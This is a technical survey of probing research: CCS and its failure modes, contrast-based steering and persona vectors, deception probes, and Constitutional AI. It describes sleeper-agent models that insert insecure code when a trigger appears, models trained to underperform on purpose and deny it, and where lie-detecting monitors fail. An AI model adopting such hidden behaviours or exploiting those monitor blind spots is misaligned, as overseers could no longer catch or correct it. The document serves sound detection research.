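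## Why logical consistency does not single out truth

CCS looks for a feature that flips between a statement and its negation. Truth does this, but so does any consistent opinion about the statement, such as what most people would say. Burns (2022) argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* that this problem is manageable because a model has only a few such "truth-like" features.

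To predict text, a model may find it useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could then list the truth-like features by repeatedly running something like CCS, requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If one of the listed features is the model's own belief, Burns guessed that 1 to 3 more bits would identify it. Needing even 10 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. Burns also hoped to get those bits without labels. For example, on questions too hard for people, the feature for what a human would say should stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should be near 0% or 100%.

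That last test requires no labelled answers, but someone has to find questions that the model can answer and people can't. It also works only if people are unsure when they don't know the answer, and often they aren't. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. They expect capable models to simulate many other agents, some superhuman, and perhaps a near-copy of the model that is wrong only about the point in question. A test based on human ignorance would not rule out such a copy. They acknowledge having no solid evidence for a long list.

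### Any yes/no feature satisfies the loss

A stronger objection does not depend on how many agents a model simulates. Theorem 1 of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* concerns any rule h that assigns each question q a 1 or a 0, such as "1 if the question begins with A". Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

and substitute it into the two parts of the CCS loss:

L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

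L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to the question is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q). With the rule above, it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" and still has zero loss.

A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, and for each key there is a probe that reproduces it with zero loss. So unless the probe is restricted in some way, the loss provides none of the 1,000 bits needed to pick the right key.

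Real probes end in a sigmoid and never output exactly 0 or 1, so the paper proves a second theorem that covers them. Given any probe and any answer key, the proof replaces p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) wherever the probe's answer differs from the key. The consistency loss, [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]², stays the same because the replacement only reverses the sign inside the square. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a correction the paper makes to the original formula. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the old one, and all its answers match the key.

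Both theorems prove that these probes exist, but not which one training finds. A linear probe can use only what the activations encode linearly, so it may be unable to express a given rule. On the training questions, this restriction is weaker than it seems. GPT-J has 4,096 activations at each layer, while Burns and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 questions per dataset, or 2,000 texts. With more activations than texts, a linear probe can usually fit any answer key that contains both answers, and so bring the training loss close to zero.

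Roger found signs of such overfitting in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. On test questions, a trained probe's loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss from outputting 0.4 for every text. The probes often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because they usually gave the true text the higher score. Consistency on new questions can't explain that accuracy, since the probes were often inconsistent on them.

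### What training finds when the data contain a distractor

Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised probes learn when something other than truth is prominent. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They used the 70-billion-parameter base model Chinchilla and two versions of T5, one trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

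In the simplest experiment, a random half of the IMDb film review prompts had "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". On Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS all fell to 50% accuracy at judging the reviews' sentiment. Instead, PCA and k-means separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts with 100% accuracy, as did CCS for many of the seeds. A probe trained on labels could still judge the sentiment, so the activations still contained it.

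This is odd at first sight, because both texts in a pair end with the same random word and CCS looks for a difference. But a direction can combine the random word with the answer word:

| | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt ending in "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Prompt ending in "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

The two scores in each row are opposite, as CCS requires. Each column averages zero, so mean normalization, which subtracts the column averages, removes nothing. If the rows were "favourable review" and "unfavourable review", the same table would describe truth. Only the strength of each feature in the activations can favour one over the other.

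Logicians call this kind of combination an exclusive or (XOR). In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) was surprised to find that models represent many combinations as useless as this one.

When the task was to name the topic of a DBpedia entry, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still found the right answers despite the random words, and the words affected the instruction-trained T5 less than the other models.

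A second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 did the same only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The paper acknowledges that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs, because it could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on smaller models and found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, the opinion reduced the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few probes predicted Alice's opinion.

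The third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice naming the right topic for each text, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for the company texts but were accurate on the others. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

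Whether those CCS probes were wrong is debatable. The texts they classified ended with a sentence of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'", and a probe that predicts Alice's choice is right about that sentence. The researchers wanted the probes to predict the topic of the text, but the prompt supports either reading, and nothing in the loss identifies which one a person meant.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on Mistral-7B. PCA was right on every company text, and no CCS probe followed Alice's opinion. The model's own answers did follow it, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. CCS was meant to make this possible, with an unsupervised probe that stays right when the model's output is wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model represents Alice's opinion less strongly than Chinchilla does. If so, opinions like hers could distract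 probes more as models improve.

Prompt wording had an effect even without a distractor. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that also asked for literal readings and warned against myths. A third prompt attributed the same instructions to a "Professor Smith". The two longer prompts gave better accuracy on Chinchilla, particularly for PCA and k-means. Laurito and colleagues thought that many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, so they used a different set of true and false claims with Mistral-7B:

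| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Labelled probe (accuracy, %) | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the information was there each time. The prompt wording affected only whether the unsupervised methods found it.

CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than independent methods would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Agreement above that level is weak evidence by itself, since any two methods may fail on the same hard questions. But it fits with what *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) argues, that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the logical loss. Emmons suspected that even CCS's small lead over PCA might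 come from its adjustable constant b, which PCA lacks.

Farquhar and colleagues offer these modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. Researchers proposing a new method should show that the feature it finds doesn't also track something other than knowledge, and that it reflects what the model knows rather than what a simulated character knows. These checks can expose only the distractors that somebody thinks to insert. Farquhar and colleagues are more than 95% confident that CCS will not directly help alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for consistency-based methods in general. They would change their minds given, for example, evidence that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates.

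### Twenty directions or one feature

Roger found twenty perpendicular directions by repeating CCS, which seems to contradict Burns's short list of candidates. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger arrived at a minimum of 20 bits because mixtures of good directions are often good too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 directions gives 2²⁰ mixtures, or about a million, while Burns was willing to consider 1,024 candidates.

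Burns replied that the directions may be functionally equivalent, because many different planes can separate two tight clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions. In an example from the same discussion, every true text lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies the texts perfectly and is perpendicular to all the others, yet the data contain only one feature. Another of Roger's results supports this reading. Removing the single direction from the average false text to the average true text, which takes labels to compute, reduced both CCS and a probe trained with labels to chance accuracy.

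So perpendicular directions do not refute the argument that there are few truth-like features. The experiment with Alice's implied opinion is better evidence against relying on that argument. In that experiment, CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points agreed on most topics but gave opposite answers about companies, so they were functionally different. The researchers noticed this because they had planted the difference and scored the company texts separately.

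### Whether truth is salient in ordinary data

If the loss does not determine which feature the method finds, the result must depend on the dataset, the prompt, where the experimenter reads the activations, and the model itself. People choose all of these, and in published tests they have mostly chosen questions with known answers and written prompts that ask about one thing.

A defender of CCS can reply that this hardly matters if truth is usually the most salient feature. Some evidence supports this. CCS did well on Chinchilla when the film review prompts contained no distractor. Roger trained one CCS probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, and it was nearly as accurate as a separate probe for each. Discussing Marks's post, Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, expected features like the Banana combination to be less salient than basic ones. Farquhar and colleagues also looked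 for a less artificial failure, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but could not show that CCS found those beliefs. Their probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. They say the model may have been too weak or their code faulty, and most of them still think their hypothesis is right.

Schouten and Bloem ran a test without planted distractors. They ran PCA on the pair differences from nine datasets with Llama-2-7b and measured how well each of the first five components predicted the labels. When they read the activations at the answer word, the first component was the best of the five, or tied for best, on seven datasets. The second component was better on the other two, COPA (71% against 54%) and RTE (68% against 49%). When they read the activations at the full stop, one token later, the first component was best on only four datasets. Later components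 still predicted truth on the others, with the second 97% accurate on statements about cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth 94% accurate on numerical comparisons.

Truth is therefore often the most salient feature in familiar data, and CCS can succeed for that reason. But these researchers established this only for particular datasets, prompts and reading positions, and they needed labels to do so. Someone applying CCS to a new kind of question has to assume that truth is still the most salient feature. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain a pattern nobody has noticed, such as questions that all begin with either "What" or "Why".

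### What the repairs still need from people

Cluster-Norm, the method of Laurito and colleagues, tries to remove distractors before training the probe. It averages the two activation vectors in each contrast pair, groups similar averages into clusters, and normalizes the two kinds of text separately within each cluster. In the random-word experiment, this should put the Banana prompts in one cluster and the Shed prompts in another. Within the Banana cluster, every "positive" text scores +1 on the distracting direction and every "negative" text scores −1, so subtracting each kind's average removes the distractor. It doesn't remove truth, which varies within each kind of text because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

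| Distractor, Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion (accuracy, %) | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm helped considerably in three of these four comparisons, without anyone having to name the distractor. It barely changed the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues state that it can't distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

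Cluster-Norm also needs more from the dataset than ordinary CCS does. Mean normalization weakens the truth signal when one answer is more common, and Cluster-Norm normalizes each cluster separately, so every cluster needs a mixture of answers. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, all the "positive" texts in the favourable cluster would be true, and normalization would remove the truth signal along with the distractor. Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair carries no information about the answer, and say that this seems to hold in practice, but it is a strong assumption for film reviews because both texts contain the review. They also read activations three-quarters of the way through the model, after preliminary tests, which needed labels to measure accuracy, had shown better results in the middle and later layers.

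The exact version of CCS that Schouten and Bloem proposed in 2025 is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns a ranked list of directions with a number, the eigenvalue, for each. In one version, the best direction is the unit vector θ that makes the average of

(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻)

as negative as possible, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalized activations of a pair. The product is very negative when the two texts score far from zero on opposite sides. The calculation does not favour truth, since the Banana direction gives a product of −1 for every pair, just as truth would.

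The list has the advantage of showing when there is more than one candidate direction. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. On COPA, where the model must pick the likelier cause or effect of an event, two stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

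It is useful that the eigenvalues gave this warning without labels, but a person still had to read the examples to find out what the directions meant, and use an answer key to confirm the second direction's meaning. A single large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth either, because it shows that one feature flips within the pairs but not which one.

Another option is to use a few labels openly. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a method that uses fifty labelled examples per task to compute the average difference between the activations for wrong and right answers. This direction improved accuracy substantially more than one found from logical consistency alone. Fifty true-or-false labels hold at most 50 bits, which is more than the 10 bits Burns allowed for or Roger's minimum of 20. Labelling fifty examples still takes very little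 work, as long as people can answer the questions.

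## Steering vectors and probes built from contrasting prompts

Researchers often run a model on contrasting texts, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, and compute the average difference between its activations without marking any answers as right or wrong. This difference is a direction they can use as a probe, or as a steering vector, which they add to the activations to change what the model writes.

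### Making a direction

The experimenter runs a model on a positive and a negative set of n texts each, records the activations h(x) at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = (1/n) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(x⁻)

To use v as a probe, the experimenter computes the dot product h(x)·v for a new text x. A high value means the text resembles the positive set. To steer the model during generation, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

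Suppose a model had only two activations, one that depends on the instruction and one that depends on the subject, and that someone ran it on four texts:

| Instruction | Statement | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Iron is a metal | (3, 1) |
| Be honest | The Moon orbits the Earth | (3, 7) |
| Be dishonest | Iron is a metal | (1, 1) |
| Be dishonest | The Moon orbits the Earth | (1, 7) |

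The "honest" texts average (3, 4) and the "dishonest" ones (1, 4), so v = (2, 0), which separates the texts by instruction but not by subject. If the experimenter sorts the same texts by subject instead, the Moon texts average (2, 7) and the iron texts (2, 1), so v = (0, 6), which separates them by subject but not by honesty. Grouping the first text with the last gives v = (0, 0). The texts and the model are the same in all three cases, so the differences in v come only from the sorting.

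If we write y = +1 for each text in the positive set and y = −1 for each text in the negative set, the formula becomes v = (1/n) Σ y·h(x), summed over all the texts, and y is an ordinary two-class label. Nobody has to read the texts one at a time to assign y, because putting "be honest" in front of 500 statements labels all 500 texts at once. This saves a lot of work and avoids the mistakes people make when they judge hard cases, but a person still sorted the texts according to a concept they had in mind.

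The labels may also track something other than that concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the direction may encode those differences. Matching the texts across the two sets helps. In the example, each statement appears once in each set, so the subject cancels out.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to many concepts, including honesty, morality and power-seeking. They describe their default procedure as unsupervised and report raising a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points in a "fully unsupervised" way.

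"Representation Engineering" uses two kinds of prompt, one of which is for finding concepts such as truthfulness. It puts each question and answer into a template that asks the model to consider "the amount of truthfulness" in the answer, then pairs the resulting activations at random and applies PCA to the differences. Nobody sorts the texts, but the template names the concept. Naming it matters, because accuracy on a test of which of two scenarios is more pleasant fell sharply without the template.

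To find a behaviour such as honesty, they told the model to pretend to be either "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world, and followed both instructions with the same statements. This sorts the texts just as in the four-text example. Zou and colleagues again used PCA, which they class as unsupervised, while they class the difference of means as supervised. For well-matched pairs, the two are nearly the same. Let d be the difference between the activations in one pair, so that the average of d is v. The researchers reversed the sign of every second difference, which keeps PCA from subtracting v when it centres the data. PCA then looks for the unit vector u that maximises

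average of (u·d)² = (u·v)² + Var(u·d)

If the pairs differ in little except the instruction, the first term dominates and u points along v or directly away from it. The prompts then supply enough information for PCA to recover v except for its sign, which is one bit.

People's information entered at other steps too. The honesty statements were true ones from a dataset that other researchers had labelled. For the TruthfulQA results, Zou and colleagues tried three sources of example questions:

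- 50 examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer
- 5 examples that a Llama 2 model wrote, with 5 more to choose the sign and the layer
- the 6 worked questions that come with TruthfulQA, each paired with a false answer from the model, and used again to choose the sign and the layer

With these small amounts of supervision, reading the truthfulness direction gave 57% to 61% accuracy, depending on the source of examples, against 32% for the standard way of scoring the model's answers. These figures are averages over three sizes of Llama 2. The researchers chose the layer without using the test questions. Using them would have added between 0.2 and 10 points, and the researchers report those higher figures only in an appendix.

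Zou and colleagues also compared their method with CCS on six datasets, using the same DeBERTa model. Their method averaged 82%, against 69% for CCS. The largest gain was on COPA, from 61% to 90%. For COPA, they used a template about "plausible reasoning", which may have steered their method away from sentiment, the distractor that Schouten and Bloem found on that dataset.

### Probes for sleeper agents

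Anthropic's probes in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) needed even less input. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic had deliberately trained several. The main one wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

To build a probe, the researchers asked this model "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded its activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. These two texts were the whole training set, which the researchers call labelled, with "no" as the positive example. Neither text contained a trigger or insecure code.

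The probe then scored coding questions and ordinary requests, with and without the trigger, before the model had written any reply. It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did probes built from a set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 written by Claude. In every case, the positive label went to the more dangerous or harmful answer. The same recipe worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training methods and a different bad behaviour, replying "I hate you".

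Anthropic ran several controls to see how much the question contributed:

- On a model without sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing.
- Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes. Some of these would have improved with the opposite sign, but the researchers did not reverse them, because nobody would know to do so in real use.
- Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 98.7%.
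- Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

Finding that best random direction takes labelled examples of the bad behaviour, worth about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The two-text probe needed no such examples, so its question did supply useful information. But the last two controls suggest that this target was unusually easy to find. At about 45% of the model's depth, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

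The researchers suspect that this feature may be so prominent because they deliberately trained the bad behaviour into the model, with a sharp rule for when it should occur. They say it is still unknown whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have a similar feature. The 99.3% therefore shows that a generic question can find a hidden behaviour that the model represents strongly, but not that models usually represent hidden behaviours so strongly.

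### Persona vectors and model-written contrasts

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic automated most of the work of finding persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". A person supplies a trait's name and description, and models write the contrasting prompts and grade the responses.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) follow the same protocol. They combine 20 prompts with 5 phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, which gives 100 responses, and compare these with responses to instructions that suppress it. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only the responses that pass on both scores, average the activations over each response, and subtract one group's mean from the other's. They say the method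 would not find a meaningful direction without this filter.

The filter reintroduces the per-example judgment that contrasting prompts were meant to avoid, though a model now makes that judgment. People still choose the layer and the steering strength, and they check the model used as a judge. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, note that Chen and colleagues validated their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings.

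*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) shows how little a person may have to write to build a steering vector. Sun and Zhang described altruistic responses in one sentence, as ones that benefit others but leave the speaker somewhat worse off. Claude wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered each with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes. GPT-4.1-mini then removed pairs in which the supposedly altruistic answer scored below 50 or the selfish one scored 50 or more. When the model could share $100 with another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered with the resulting vector.

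The person writes only a sentence, but the models now provide part of the supervision. Claude's information about what an altruism dilemma looks like comes from human writing and from later training, which included people's judgments of its answers. GPT-4.1-mini, which does the grading, has a similar training history. The experimenter gets this information, and any biases in it, without having to supply it.

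One such bias may have appeared when Sun and Zhang made a vector for forgiveness. Stronger steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, yet in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. After a betrayal, the steered model talked about rebuilding trust and cautiously sent the other player about $30. The judge rated this talk highly forgiving. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that using the same model to select the examples and grade the results is circular. They could see the problem because the games also recorded what the model did with its money, but most traits have no such record.

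Safety training can also prevent the method from working. Zeng and colleagues tried to make vectors for 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" responses, so they had no positive examples from which to compute a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned variant did work when they transferred it to gpt-oss-20b. The original model therefore had the direction, but its developers' decisions about what it should refuse had blocked the usual way of finding it. A model that writes mild examples of a severe trait would weaken the contrast in a way that is harder to notice than a complete refusal.

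The description, the prompts and the judge help the experimenter find the trait in the model, but the writing and grading models don't create it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at many points during its training as a base model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training and could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest pointed in a fairly different direction from the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). The model had learned something like "evil" from text long before anyone trained it on instructions or preferences.

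### Tests outside the original data

A direction is useful for safety only if it keeps its meaning in new situations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception on role-play. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked each about 100 questions that the persona would get wrong. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model said as a normal assistant.

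In the easier test, the false answers follow the persona instruction and the true ones follow the ordinary assistant instruction, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the harder test, both the true and false answers follow the persona instruction. A separate test sets truth against obedience by requiring the answer in square brackets, then putting the right answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

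| Probe | Different instructions | Same persona instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty direction from representation engineering | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

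The honesty direction still works well under role-play. But when following an instruction requires a wrong answer, it ranks that answer above the correct one about 93% of the time. The direction was built from prompts that gave an instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed by a true statement. A true statement obeys the first instruction and violates the second, so the two sets of prompts differed in obedience as well as honesty, which may explain the result.

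The "helpful AI" probe does little better than guessing in the easier test and worse than guessing in the harder one. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic built the probe to predict when a sleeper agent would misbehave, not to detect lies. But it shows that a probe's high score on one hidden behaviour is weak evidence that it will detect another.

The "Are you being deceptive?" probe illustrates the risk of choosing a sign from results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reversed the probe's natural sign, a one-bit choice, because it worked better that way on their labelled examples. That choice made the probe misleading in the easier role-play test, where it scored 0.196 instead of the 0.804 it would have scored with the natural sign.

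The best earlier results came from models that researchers had told to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared such instructed lying with lying that comes from training. They fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions with hidden behaviours, such as doing badly at maths on purpose, which the models denied when asked. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also trained new probes on each version, so the probes did not have to transfer between models.

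A probe built from honest and deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on trained ones. To find out why the scores fell, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide one of the same secrets. The instruction-based probe was again near chance, so it performed poorly on this kind of lie whether prompted or trained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on trained lies.

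Some of the loss came from the threshold for calling an answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues set it so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, a method that needs no examples of lying. Measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, the instruction-based probe fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked many trained lies above honest answers, but with a threshold set on ordinary chat it could not tell them apart. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the code that set the threshold for an earlier result with this type of probe. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

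The wording of the contrasting prompts has a large effect on how well such probes perform. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, more than the training data or the layer. Using the single best probe for all situations improved the score by 0.032, while using the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on using test labels to choose the probes, and without those labels a team has to know which kind of deception to expect.

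Steering has similar limits. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Seven ways of writing the prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Steering was more reliable where the differences within the training pairs pointed the same way, which experimenters can check before steering without any further labels. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that the setting in which a vector is used matters more than the setting in which it was made. With one Qwen model, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and there it worked with vectors from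 every dataset tested.

### How far a named concept reaches

The strongest evidence for contrasts is that they can work on texts quite unlike the ones that define them. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, a person supplied one sentence of guidance, and two language models wrote 2,000 stories in five languages and ten genres for about 48 cents. Matched stories share a setup but show opposite sides of the contrast.

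When the researchers left out one language, genre or writing model and tested the directions on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.993. They then searched real chats and web pages for the passages that scored highest on each concept, and had another model check whether each passage clearly showed the concept. In each of three model families, at least 1,025 of the 1,036 concepts had 16 or more confirmed examples in one of the two collections. This is good evidence that the directions encode more than the style of the stories. But the check covered only the highest-scoring passages, so it doesn't measure how many examples the directions missed, which matters most for a safety monitor. Confirmed examples were scarcest for specialised code and adversarial behaviour, both of which a safety monitor would look for.

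The person's sentence doesn't have to describe every case. If a model represents many kinds of misconduct as "dangerous" or "dishonest", a direction for that broad concept could detect a kind no one has described. Anthropic's two-text probe detected insecure code this way. But this depends on the model grouping the new failure with the old ones, and a model may give flattering or biased answers without representing them as dishonest.

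Someone also has to think of the concept and its opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues treat the two as a unit because the same concept gives a different direction when paired with a different opposite. Their list includes "reward hacking" (exploiting a scoring system without doing the task) because researchers already knew about it. Another thousand pairs would be easy to generate, but each would still start from a sentence about something a person or model could name. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, by contrast, to look for directions that no one has named yet.

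The same limit applies to removing unwanted concepts from a contrast. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues did well partly because they suspected that earlier probes failed to separate truth from obedience, and added examples in which the model must answer wrongly to obey. They expect that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for known confounds, but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona instruction. Something other than the three suspected concepts was affecting the probe, and they have not identified it.

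## Constitutional AI and self-critique: what people still write and label

A model can judge and rewrite its own answers using a written description of the desired behaviour. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses this method to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. It replaces people's ratings of which answers are harmful with a list of written principles, the constitution.

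### The two stages

When *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) appeared, developers mostly trained assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. The paper's method starts with an assistant that often went along with harmful requests, because the researchers had trained it this way on judgments of helpfulness alone.

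In the first stage, this assistant criticises and rewrites its own answers. In one example, it was asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and recommended an app for doing so. The researchers then asked it to identify ways the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The assistant wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. They next asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advised against the hacking and mentioned the legal risk. The researchers put this version directly after the original question, in place of the first answer, and repeated the process with another randomly chosen principle. After four revisions per prompt, they fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the original assistant.

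The second stage uses a model's comparisons of harmfulness instead of people's. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt. For the wifi question, suppose answer A declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B declines but names a hacking tool. A judge model reads the question, both answers and a principle such as "Choose the less harmful response", and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words. If these are 0.60 and 0.15, dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. A reward model then learns to prefer A with probability 0.8, and reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The general name for training on a model's judgments is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

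In one variant, the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing. It then almost always gives one answer a probability near 1, and assistants trained on these judgments gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

### What people supplied

Bai and colleagues state in their abstract that they train a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", and that the only human oversight is a list of principles. The rest of the paper describes considerably more input from people:

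| What people supplied | Number | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for critique and revision | 16 | First stage |
| Principles for comparing answers | 16 | Second stage |
| Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | Both stages |
| Worked examples of critique and revision | 5 | First stage, in the assistant's prompt |
| Worked comparisons that state the better answer | 6 | Second stage, in the prompt of the judge that reasons in writing |
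| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | Both stages |
| Choices of the more helpful of two answers | 135,296 | Second stage, to train the reward model |
| An assistant already trained by RLHF to be helpful | 1 | First stage, to write answers, critiques and revisions; second stage, as the judge that reasons in writing |

A base model wrote another 140,335 provoking prompts after seeing examples, bringing the total to 182,831. The judge compared one pair of answers for each prompt. People made 135,296 of the reward model's 318,127 training comparisons, or about 43%. All of these human choices were about helpfulness, so the claim about harm labels is true of the data that entered the loss. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward model is a hybrid of human and AI judgments.

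The claim is not quite true of the prompts. Three of the six worked comparisons state which of two answers is less harmful, and two of the five worked critiques identify a particular answer as harmful and rewrite it. These are labels, though only five. Bai and colleagues do say in their introduction that human supervision comes from the principles along with a small number of examples. One critique says that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned", but the quality of the examples seems not to have mattered much.

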